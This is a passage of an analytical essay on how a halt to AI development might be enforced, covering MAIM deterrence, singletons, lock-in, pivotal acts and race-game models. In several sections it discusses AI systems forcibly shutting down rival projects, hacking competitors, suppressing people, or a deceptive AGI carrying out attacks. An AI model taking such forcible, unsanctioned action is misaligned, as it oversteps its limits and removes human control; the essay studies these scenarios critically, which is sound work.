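Its preferred alternative is to reverse the plan, at least at first, by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. The pause would be more stable, and governments could allow more chips later if necessary, whereas few would agree to destroy data centres they had already built. The drawbacks are that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that systems which gain ability through size may be easier to align. In the discussion under *AI 2040*, a commenter who favours tight limits on chip supply guesses that such limits could provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The AI Futures Project lists a much longer halt, "Plan S", among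 its options and accepts that it might be better than Plan A.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rival powers might also hold each other back without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect a state to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give the rival overwhelming power. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

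MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state strikes first, before the rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They mainly want to deter fully automated AI research. They consider the threat practical because frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, and because most AI companies have poor security.

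MAIM enforces a halt through repeated threats. An attack stops one project until the rival repairs the damage, and after that only the prospect of another attack holds the rival back. Every state has to keep watching the others and stay able to strike, and its rivals have to believe each time that it would.

A threat from one power might not make the other halt even once. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument that it would into three steps, with China making the threat and the United States in the lead. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a superintelligent United States to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would do enough damage to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The combined probability is about 25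 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how quickly the probability falls even if each step is more likely than not. Whether such a standoff would last for years is a further question, and Delaney thinks the answer depends on verification.

Several critics from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even then, because the racing state has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and the other states can infer its intentions from its persistence. That is plausible, but the other states would then have to carry out their threat, perhaps many times, against a nuclear power.

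Another objection is that this kind of deterrence is temporary. Gan cites Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue that technological advances can end it. As dangerous systems need fewer chips, a state can bury its project or spread it over many sites, and its rivals may no longer know what to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja concede most of this in advance, since they want MAIM to hold only "for some years", until states can move to a system they can verify better. They argue that governments are unlikely to accept inspections without pressure, and that the danger of sabotage provides that pressure.

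This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a bridge, but compute would keep growing under MAIM, so the verified system that replaced it might have a short response window from the first day, which is the problem in Gan's model. The same growth weakens another of the replies. David Abecassis, another critic, warned that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years. That may be true with today's compute, but by Forethought's arithmetic it would stop being true after a hundredfold increase.

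MAIM also conflicts with one way to lengthen the response window. Delaney points out that anyone who favours MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the very highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals must be able to see what a project is doing and disrupt it. In Gan's model, better protection of the leader's methods is one of the most effective ways to gain time. If that protection halved the rate of diffusion, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12.

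## Whether a single controlling power could make prevention permanent

A halt between two rival powers fails once one of them could resume and catch up before the other has time to respond. A single power with a large enough lead has no such rival. It could stop everyone else, keep improving its own technology, and leave most of the monitoring to AI systems. If it could do this forever, it would not matter whether solving alignment took five years or three hundred.

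### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that the one agency at the top of a singleton can, at a minimum, prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy and effectively control major features of its territory, such as taxation.

The term "singleton" covers more than a world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that stayed in the background and enforced a few basic rules. A singleton could even exist without a ruler, if every advanced society came to hold the same values or adopted a moral code whose followers favour one another, giving everyone else a reason to join. Bostrom groups these together because all of them could solve global coordination problems, including arms races.

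If everyone came to hold values that ruled out a race, competitive pressure would end because nobody would need stopping. A singleton that rules by superior force leaves other people's reasons to race intact, so it has to keep enforcing prevention, even if that takes little effort. Prevention is then permanent only if the singleton can enforce it permanently.

### Why control might become cheaper

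Bostrom expects that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superior technology to keep others from catching up, especially in areas that matter to its security. He argues that a singleton, once formed, might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and similar technologies let it prevent challenges from within. He also mentions that cryptography could work against central control.

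Economic growth could reduce the share of its economy that a controlling power spends on watching everyone else. If that share starts at 5 percent, and the economy grows by 10 percent a year while the cost of watching grows by 3 percent, it falls to 0.7 percent after thirty years. One participant in an online debate about AI regulation argued that an aligned AI running industry and security forces could also claim unused resources in space, leaving any later AI hopelessly behind in resources even if it caught up technologically. The reply was that people would find this expansion frightening and try to rein it in, so an AI that took their wishes seriously might have to wait a long time for permission.

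However, the cost of watching may grow quickly. If falling compute requirements make it grow by 15 percent a year, the share rises from 5 to 19 percent over the same thirty years. The lead may also stop growing. In Gan's model, a follower absorbs about 10.6 percent of the gap each month by copying. If the leader advances at a steady pace, the gap stops growing once the follower copies as much each month as the leader adds. Even a follower that did no research of its own would then never be more than about nine months behind. To get further ahead, the controlling power would have to keep its methods secret or deprive others of the chips they need to use them. The argument that control would be cheap therefore depends more on preventing copying than on the size of the lead.

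### Institutions that do not age

No government has lasted for ever. The usual reasons are that rulers die, their successors want something else, officials stop following the founders' intentions, and subjects rebel. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would remove most of these causes and make it technically possible for institutions to pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

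The argument for permanence starts with digital records, which can survive indefinitely if their keepers store many copies and repair errors by comparing them. An institution could preserve its goals this way, in far more detail than a written constitution allows, along with the AI systems that interpret them. It could take questions the founders had not foreseen to a system that still understood their intentions as well as it did at the start. AI systems don't die or retire, so no new generation has to learn the goals. If one system's goals began to drift, the others could compare it with a stored original and replace it. The same systems could do the work of soldiers and police, whose refusal to obey has brought down many governments.

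The conclusion assumes that somebody can build AGI that reliably pursues the goals it is given. It also assumes that the institution starts with overwhelming power, for instance because most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself, and that it never meets anything stronger, such as an alien civilisation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will want it or that it would be good.

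The assumption about alignment is the hardest to reconcile with a decisive act, which is supposed to buy time because nobody yet knows how to align powerful AI. During that time, the controlling power has to rely on people and on weaker or less trustworthy systems, which are exposed to most of the old causes of failure. By the time it has AI that could safely run a permanent institution, alignment is largely solved and the halt has served its main purpose. The argument therefore shows how a power might keep a settlement in place once it had reliable AI, but gives much less reason to expect the settlement to survive the decades before that.

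The idea of lock-in, meaning societies that stay stable for billions of years, had little detailed support before 2022. *Weak point in "most important century"* named it as one of the weakest parts of its writer's own blog series on AI's long-run importance. It described the series' treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy", and that treatment rested partly on informal notes by Riedel. More recently, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argued that if AI led to explosive technological progress, many new ways to make institutions persist would arrive in quick succession. A reader asked whether values would still hold steady if several undying institutions had conflicting ones. The question matters because one institution can be stable only if the others lose or give way.

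### The arithmetic of permanence

Permanent prevention is hard to achieve because even a small risk of failure adds up over time. Suppose a controlling power has a 1 percent chance each year of losing control, whether through a secret project, a revolt or a quarrel among its rulers. It would have about a 37 percent chance of keeping control for a century and no chance of keeping it for ever.

Now suppose the yearly risk starts at *h* and halves every *T* years. The chance of never failing is

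e^(−hT / ln 2)

With *h* at 1 percent and *T* at ten years, the chance of lasting indefinitely is about 87 percent. Nearly all the danger falls in the first few decades, and a power that survives them will probably survive indefinitely. The table gives the chance of lasting for various periods. The rates are illustrative, since nobody can measure how often such a power would fail.

| Yearly risk of failure | 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
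|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 74% | 37% | Under 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 97% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every 10 years | 88% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 78% | 58% | 49% | 49% |
| 1%, falling ever more slowly (0.5% after 10 years, 0.25% after 30, 0.09% after 100) | 87% | 79% | 63% | 0 |
| 1%, doubling every 10 years | 36% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0 |

Permanent prevention therefore requires a failure rate that keeps falling fast enough. If the decline keeps slowing, as in the fifth row, the power may last a very long time but will eventually fail. The same is true if some minimum risk remains despite every precaution.

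Better surveillance and more reliable AI would lower the rate, while better algorithms and leaks from the leader's own research would raise it by reducing what a secret project needs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons to expect the rate to fall once aligned AI runs the institution. Before then, the last row is a real possibility, and a power in that position would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting thirty years.

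Prevention may also not need to be permanent. Any constant annual risk of failure would eventually end a power that tried to rule forever, but a power that only has to last until alignment is solved can tolerate some risk. If solving alignment takes thirty years and makes further prevention unnecessary, a power with a 1 percent annual risk of failure has a 74 percent chance of lasting long enough. Cutting the annual risk to 0.1 percent raises that chance to 97 percent.

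### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A controlling power might have reasons to stay in place after somebody solves alignment. Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis is about technology in general. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* recounts his comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a white ball is a technology that does a great deal of good and a black ball is one that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's people or cutting global output by more than half for over a decade.

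The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people have many different motives, so there is usually somebody willing to do even a terrible thing. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* by Bostrom includes a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which ordinary people could make nuclear weapons from materials they can easily get.

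Bostrom's remedy for such a world would be much stronger preventive policing and global governance. His most extreme example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor what they do. A commenter on *The vulnerable world hypothesis Nick Bostrom's new paper* took this as a hypothetical, not a policy proposal, but still suggested that he reconsider the passage before publication.

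*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes a passage in which Bostrom describes protection against such dangers as a considerable reason for surveillance and global governance, but only in rough proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He then discusses the disadvantages. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a black ball should give the argument about a tenth of the weight that someone certain of one would, and then subtract the danger of the surveillance itself.

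AI would fit Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis if a dangerous system needed only a consumer graphics card. His panopticon would then no longer be far-fetched. The example is best read as showing how much enforcement could eventually be needed if compute requirements keep falling and nobody finds a defence.

### Barten's objection

Otto Barten co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU*, and his organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, informs the public about AI risk. He argues that proponents of a decisive act have concentrated too much on hardware and left unstated the political suppression needed to make its effect last. If an AI burned the world's GPUs, people could make more, so the AI would have to stop them. Barten expects people to rise up against this restriction if nobody has explained the reason for it. In his view, the AI would therefore have to suppress people permanently to prevent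 misaligned superintelligence permanently, and it could then control many things besides GPUs.

One critic doubts that any pivotal act could work unless the AI's developers became, in effect, a world government. Another objects that proponents treat a political problem as a technical one. A ban on AGI restricts people's freedom, so either a majority agrees to it and enforces it on a minority, or a minority imposes it on everyone with overwhelming force, as a pivotal act would.

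The objection is right that someone has to keep people from rebuilding, but it probably overstates how many people would have to be restrained at first, because hardly anyone can build an advanced chip factory. Governments already forbid uranium enrichment, and they do it without suppressing the population at large. Christiano's "singleton-lite" relies on the same fact. If the controlling power explains its reasons and most people accept them, it only has to restrain those who don't.

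The objection gets stronger over time. As dangerous systems need fewer chips, the ban has to cover more people and more ordinary activities. Public support may also weaken. People who remember a near-catastrophe might accept inspections for the rest of their lives, but a permanent ban also needs the support of their great-grandchildren, who will know about the danger only from school. If most people come to oppose the ban, the controlling power must either give it up or enforce it against the majority.

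### An AI that shows the danger and switches itself off

Barten instead proposes a "gentle foom", after a slang term for an AI that improves itself extremely fast. An aligned AI about to become superintelligent would demonstrate its abilities without hurting anyone, tell the world that AI could destroy it and that regulation could prevent this, and switch itself off. People could then decide for themselves whether to regulate AI and hardware. Barten prefers this because nobody would be subject to an AI that enforced its own or its makers' values against their will, with no way to change those values later.

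The demonstration alone would not end the pressure, because nothing in the plan physically prevents a rival from continuing. Governments would have to enforce the halt with much the same registers, inspectors and sanctions as any other. Consent would reduce resistance to these measures, but inspectors would still need to find hidden chips.

The demonstration could still make enforcement easier. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever the other country does. If the demonstration convinced that leader, both countries might prefer to wait as long as the other waited, and inspectors would only have to reassure each that the other was waiting. That would reduce competitive pressure in a way that no act against hardware does.

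Leaders might also draw the opposite lesson, because they would have seen that superintelligence is possible and how much power it gives its owner. One participant in the debate over AI regulation expects more powerful AI to strengthen both the fear of disaster and the wish to build it first. An AI that could have seized the world but obediently switched itself off instead would be the best evidence so far that alignment works. A rival might conclude that it could align its own system too, or that the developer could switch the AI on again because it still had the files.

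Barten's plan shares one difficulty with the acts it is meant to replace. The AI must be powerful enough to shock the world and aligned well enough to do no harm and then stop. A developer that can build such an AI has already solved much of the problem that governments would want more time to see solved.

### Abuse of power and uncorrected mistakes

If the controlling power lasts, people have to live under it even if it is bad. Bostrom lists what normally limits the damage when a single state goes wrong. Other states may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Their inventions eventually reach it, and reformers can cite their success. None of these checks would exist under a bad singleton. A good singleton could choose to reduce the danger by preserving different societies within itself.

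Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports efforts to restrain AI development, but his central concern about them is concentration of power. He thinks this danger is greater between countries than within one. An aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any, because it is separate from the companies it regulates. No comparable neutral body oversees the great powers, so whoever decides which AI projects may proceed is likely to control the most powerful AI as well. He is most worried about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, enforces restraint through AI-powered military dominance. He also finds the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody anywhere is doing forbidden research much scarier than monitoring chips.

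He does see one advantage in control by a single power. Under an agreement between rivals, somebody has to judge whether the next, more capable system is safe enough to build. That may require a country to show its most valuable secrets to inspectors who might pass them on. A power that imposes restraint on others can judge its own projects without sharing anything with them. Keeping its secrets would make it easier for that power to resume development safely, but would also prevent anyone else from checking its decision.

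Carlsmith points out that a race could also put too much power in a few hands. A halt might give people time to prepare better safeguards. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what they do and giving their powers an expiry date. These are sensible protections against abuse, but each gives somebody a way to end or weaken the halt, and a power that removed every threat to its control would also remove most ways to correct it.

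### What each year of waiting costs

Delay would do harm even under a benevolent power, because people would go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith puts annual deaths at about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent, and assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, or roughly 10 percent a century. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks entirely, another year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than a threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The threshold is about 0.1 for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future and about 1 for someone who cares about people alive now.

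Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing and disease. On those numbers, immediate development lengthens the average life even if it has almost a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. When he allows for delay, the best wait is usually less than ten years. In his basic model, never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress.

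To compare the two approaches, suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, and that each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk.

| Basis for the decision | Yearly cost of waiting | Best delay | Risk accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model, people alive now | 2.5% | 3.2 years | 9.8% |
| Carlsmith's death rate, people alive now | 0.75% | 8 years | 3.4% |
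| Carlsmith's risk to civilisation | 0.1% | 17 years | 0.5% |

Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from the death rate. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the proportion of people who actually die each year. With Carlsmith's rate, Bostrom's formula gives 8.6 years. The other large difference is the moral weight given to future generations. Someone who counts them will wait much longer and accept much less risk, and Carlsmith considers ignoring them a glaring omission.

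In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply apparently from Bostrom says that he would not endorse the existing-people view all things considered. The paper denies that its analysis supports any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads it as an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

None of the three delays in the table is permanent. Waiting is worthwhile only while safety research keeps reducing the risk, so the case for a halt weakens as the research succeeds. A world without superintelligence is also not safe. If its annual risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent, Carlsmith's figure, it has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding one for a thousand years, even if the halt never fails. A controlling power might improve those odds by preventing wars and engineered pandemics, but this would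 be an additional argument for its rule and would require powers beyond those needed to enforce the halt.

The timing of the halt also matters, because Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, when they can test it and use it to help. A halt that keeps everyone from building such a system also keeps researchers from studying it. A controlling power could build one for research while stopping everyone else. This might shorten the delay, but the one organisation that nobody can restrain would then have the most dangerous system.

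### Why the halt might never end

A temporary halt could also become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to getting into cold water, where a swimmer who has resolved to go in still hesitates because the shock is immediate and the pleasure comes later. Leaders might set a launch date, decide when it arrives that it is too soon, and do the same with every later date. Even leaders with consistent preferences could keep postponing the launch if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because waiting a few more decades would suit them, and others would replace them by the time they were old.

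Competitive pressure makes developers careless, but it also normally prevents endless delay, since if one developer waited, another would go ahead. Bostrom is therefore more concerned about endless delay under a single dominant actor, or under an international body with wide discretion over timing. A controlling power removes both effects of competition. An expiry date could replace the lost pressure to proceed only if someone other than the controlling power could enforce it.

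## Pressure before the act and inside the group that carries it out

A controlling power may have no rivals left, but it had rivals before the act, and its own members can become rivals afterwards. The act may therefore shift competitive pressure to an earlier period or to different people without ending it.

### Critch's case against the intention

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a plan for a decisive act does harm for years beforehand, even if nobody ever carries it out. He considers an AI company that intends to use its first AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. Force here includes hacking competitors and destroying their data, releasing tiny robots that wreck chips without hurting anyone, flooding the media with campaigns against competitors, and making threats.

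Once competitors learn of a plan for a decisive act, they know that whoever finishes first will control the future and choose which theory of AI safety to apply. Each would rather make that choice itself, so each takes more risks to finish first. Competitors also fear for their own safety, because an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure people. The plan wouldn't stay secret for long, since staff change jobs and talk.

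The plan also damages the company from within. It has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions stop cooperating with it. As it grows, employees who question the plan start to look like possible traitors. If the company ever controls a very powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves, which is when a rash decision would do the most harm. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive should be nervous about employees who would break into other companies for the greater good, because they might also walk out with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their employer.

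These are predictions, and Critch offers no case of a company that suffered this way. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han supports one part of the argument, since its players tended to respond to an unsafe move with one of their own. It can't show whether a bigger prize makes people less careful. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models as players, the winner's prize was fixed at 100 and only the level of risk varied.

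### The missing premise

Critch sets out the usual argument for forcible shutdown in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the others.

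Critch accepts the first step. He accepts the second if "the group allows" becomes "the world allows". The third then no longer follows, because somebody else might stop the other projects. Long before AGI, the company will probably have systems with surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can then help regulate AI.

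A commenter on the post replied that supporters of forcible shutdown also assume nobody else will act in time, so they aren't committing a fallacy. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defended that assumption in the replies to *Pivotal act intentions* with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The danger of a plague is obvious and no large industry depends on the research, yet governments had not banned it. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that he should lose some credit for this prediction, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development. They still hadn't stopped it by the autumn of 2026, when the White House accord set no limit on the speed of development.

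The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether outsiders would act in time. But Critch is right that the premise needs its own defence, and that it is a political claim that AI developers have no special ability to judge.

### Emergency tools and who holds them

Critch thinks shutting down dangerous AI by force is sometimes acceptable, and that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that don't rely on nuclear explosions. These could stop an AI that had escaped onto the internet, or a country developing AGI irresponsibly, with less damage than bombs. But he objects to AI companies planning to build and use such tools themselves. A company's competitors will react to the plan, and the company would probably rely on an AGI to carry out the attack. If that AGI were deceptive, the company would have ordered it to break into other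 people's property all over the world.

The distinction helps with the race between companies, because a neutral body with emergency tools doesn't threaten them the way a rival company with those tools does. It helps less between countries, where no such body exists. Yudkowsky called the idea obviously impossible in real life and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, as an easier exercise. When Critch later suggested that many states and companies could each build part of such a system, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how frightening any such plan is. His objection about monitoring is persuasive, because emergency tools are useless unless somebody finds the emergency, so a plan that relies on them still requires most of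 the enforcement.

### A game in which control rewards racing

A short post, *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics*, models Critch's point about racing mathematically. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. A race may end in catastrophe for both. If there is no catastrophe, one of them builds a safe AI, which is worth more to its developer than to the other. The post compares a world where the first safe AI immediately controls all later development with one where it doesn't.

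Suppose the present situation is worth 0 to each of two developers and a catastrophe is worth −100. The first safe AI is worth 40 to its developer and 20 to the other, and each project that goes ahead has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Choices | The first safe AI controls later development | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 each | 0 each |
| A races, B waits | A −2, B −16 | A −2, B −16 |
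| Both race | −9 each | −36 each |

If both developers race and the winner takes control, only the first project can cause a catastrophe. Each developer then has a 70 percent chance of a safe AI, worth 30 on average, and a 30 percent chance of disaster, for an expected payoff of −9. If the winner doesn't take control, the second project also runs to the end, and both AIs have to be safe. The chance of that is only 49 percent, and the expected payoff is about −36.

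Without control, each developer does better by waiting, whatever the other does. With control, waiting is still the best reply to a rival who waits, but racing becomes the best reply to a rival who races. According to the post, this holds however small the advantage of being first. This is because once a rival is racing, the world will run the risk of one catastrophe anyway, so joining the race adds no danger and gives an even chance of winning.

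The result is another stag hunt, like Carlsmith's example of two countries. With these numbers, each developer waits if it thinks the other is at least 78 percent likely to wait. The post also claims that mutual restraint in this game could never survive the slightest chance of a mistake, but that is wrong here, since restraint survives until the chance of a mistake exceeds 22 percent. (The post admits that software did the algebra and that nobody checked it carefully.)

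A larger gap between winning and losing has a similar effect in other models. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. By the paper's formulas, if the winner takes everything and the countries are evenly matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, each will join a mutual pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The threshold falls to 0.8 if the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of victory when no catastrophe occurs. In Gan's model of three labs, a prize one-fifth larger would raise the monthly hurdle from 8.25 to 9.75 percent.

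A plan to control everyone else's AI makes losing the race worse, and officials may respond to that pressure as companies would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Whether they would race anyway

One commenter on Critch's post doubted that pivotal-act plans matter much, because developers already have more than enough reasons to race. Events since 2022 support this, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have raced even though, as Critch observed, they did not seem to believe in pivotal acts.

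The game shows how much depends on this reply. If both developers would race in any case, a winner who takes control reduces the risk of catastrophe from 51 to 30 percent. If they would otherwise have waited, the plan may raise the risk from zero to 30 percent. If the plan makes a race certain, it reduces the overall risk only if the chance of a race without it was above 59 percent. Someone who thinks the present race is unstoppable can therefore accept everything Critch says about incentives and still favour the plan, provided the winner's AI is safe and can stop the others.

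Developers might also race without a pivotal-act plan because they distrust each other. If each thought that the other's safe AI would be worth −25 or less to it, instead of 20, both racing would be an equilibrium even if the winner did not take control. Rivals that hostile would already show little restraint, so a pivotal-act plan could not reduce it much.

In the same discussion, Scott Alexander suggested that a well-meaning developer should use a chance to stop all rivals. He offered this as a compromise, agreeing that founding a company for that purpose was not necessarily a good idea. He argued that such a norm need not speed up the race, because good teams should be equally happy for any other good team to win, and bad teams will ignore norms anyway. That assumes good teams can recognise one another and agree on what is safe. Part of Critch's worry is that each team has its own pet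 theory of alignment and would not trust anyone else's.

Alexander also asked whether there is any reason to expect teams to be biased when they weigh the danger of acting against the danger of waiting. Even if each team is unbiased, having several teams makes it more likely that one will act too early. Suppose five teams have unsafe systems, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its own system safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41 percent, and under Alexander's norm that team acts while the others are still checking.

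Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a different objection in the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He expects careful projects to already be much slower than their competitors, so any extra step that isn't crucial for alignment could make them too late or push them to cut corners. He also argues that if people treat pivotal acts as too shameful to discuss, a project that turns out to need one will improvise it at the last minute instead of drawing on decades of careful thought. He would rather have researchers openly debate both single acts and gradual processes.

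This is a good reason not to make the subject taboo, but the problem Critch identified remains, because a company that prepares seriously enough to avoid improvising also gives its competitors better evidence that it means to act. A promise not to act would do little to calm them. Another commenter pointed out that an aligned AGI might prevent a catastrophe whatever its makers intended, and that other labs would plan for this. Some of the fear therefore comes from the capability itself, and a company can avoid causing that part only by not being so far ahead.

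### Cederborg's thought experiment

Even a perfect act may give a group less time than it appears to. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg assumes away nearly everything that could go wrong outside the group to examine what could still go wrong.

A group keeps improving a method for making its members more intelligent. To guard against hidden side effects, they use each new version on only a quarter of the members. They eventually build a limited AI that uploads them and gives them unlimited time to work. It permanently removes the threat from all other AI projects without having to interfere with them. It also keeps everybody calm, rational and sane, and ensures that any AI they build next will have exactly the goals they choose.

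The next AI would be a sovereign, one that pursues long-term goals by itself. The limited AI lets the group launch the sovereign if a majority votes for it. A majority can also take away members' votes, in case the method used to improve their intelligence damages somebody. A popular design for the sovereign already exists, and nobody has found a serious flaw in it. The group plans to keep improving its members' intelligence and to study the design for a very long time before deciding.

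Then the newest and most intelligent generation realises that the latest version of the method has changed its values, so that it now cares deeply about something that matters to nobody else. The others could discover this at any time and take away its votes, and even if they didn't, the next generation would probably have different values again. If the newest generation waits, it loses its say over the many details of the final design, including any safeguards for what only it cares about. It can keep that say by persuading the others to launch now, but then it risks launching a flawed design.

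The group might well persuade them. Its members are the most capable minds in existence, and a method that selects for people who can explain important new ideas probably selects for persuasiveness too. They could also argue honestly that long contact with the limited AI might be manipulating everyone, and that each new generation might secretly have alien values, as this one does.

Cederborg fears that the group would then succeed in building an AI with the wrong goals. His example is a published version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that a sovereign should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. That version gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed this for years. The enhanced group might also miss such a flaw, because building an AI that pursues a chosen goal and foreseeing what the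 goal would lead to are separate skills. Cederborg compares them to putting a man on the Moon and predicting how the project will change society.

The newest generation's decision resembles developer A's decision to skip a safety step. Suppose it values a sound launch on its own terms at 100, a sound launch on other people's terms at 50, and a flawed launch at 0. It thinks that if it waits, the group will find any flaw, but there is an 80 percent chance that it will lose its influence. Waiting is then worth 60, so launching now is better if the chance of a flaw is below 40 percent. If it considers a flawed launch as bad as a sound one on its own terms is good, it still accepts a risk of up to 20 percent. The group as a whole had unlimited time, so it did not need to accept any of this risk.

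### A majority that expects to shrink

In Cederborg's second example, a large population of ordinary people controls the limited AI, which will launch a sovereign if two-thirds vote for it in a referendum. More than two-thirds favour one design, but a minority with different values grows every year, openly and through ordinary politics. The majority may decide to launch while it still has the votes.

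However much time an act buys, the people who control it may still have reason to hurry. If support stands at 72 percent and falls by one point a year, the majority has a little over five years. The time bought (B) is infinite, so B ≥ N holds even if the design needs thirty years of study (N), but the majority has reason to stop studying after five.

### How much depends on the details

Cederborg admits that every detail makes the first scenario less likely, and he accepts that the newest generation might confess and hope for the best. He intends the scenario to refute the claim that people can safely leave the analysis of a sovereign's goals until after the act. One possible counterexample can show that waiting isn't certain to be safe, but it doesn't show how probable the danger is.

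The first scenario depends heavily on several assumptions. The change in values has to stay hidden long enough for the newest generation to act, even though the limited AI can keep everyone sane. The others have to remain open to persuasion by a group with an obvious incentive to hurry. A launch also has to be irreversible, or they could correct a mistake later.

The shrinking majority is more convincing because it requires only that some members disagree about a final decision, expect to lose influence over it, and are able to make it now. Most governments always meet the first two conditions. Roussel and colleagues list a related weakness of their model, which treats each country as a single actor even though an American government faces a presidential election every four years and may put staying in power ahead of the country's long-term interest. A president who controlled the only permitted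 AI project might reasonably expect a successor to use it differently.

The commenter Charbel-Raphaël objected to Cederborg's work, arguing that nobody should ever build a sovereign. Cederborg replied in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that what matters is whether somebody might build one anyway. The reply is sound, but the objection points to a remedy. If no faction could make a permanent choice for everyone else, losing a vote would matter less and factions would have less reason to rush.

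### Rules that would slow a faction down

A higher voting threshold makes it harder for the faction with changed values to win a vote. Even at its largest, a quarter of the group, the faction needs to persuade just over a third of the other members under simple majority rule, 56 percent under a two-thirds rule, and 87 percent under a 90 percent rule.

The same remedy can backfire when a majority is shrinking, and a demanding threshold is most dangerous when a faction can only just meet it. If support starts at 72 percent and falls by one point a year, a simple majority would last 22 years, so its supporters could study the design for two decades. The two-thirds rule would cut this to about five years. A 75 percent threshold would prevent the launch unless support recovered.

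A required delay with a second vote deals with this better. If the majority had to win again after ten years, it would expect to have only 62 percent by then and would gain nothing by voting early. But the rule does not help if the same two-thirds can abolish it first.

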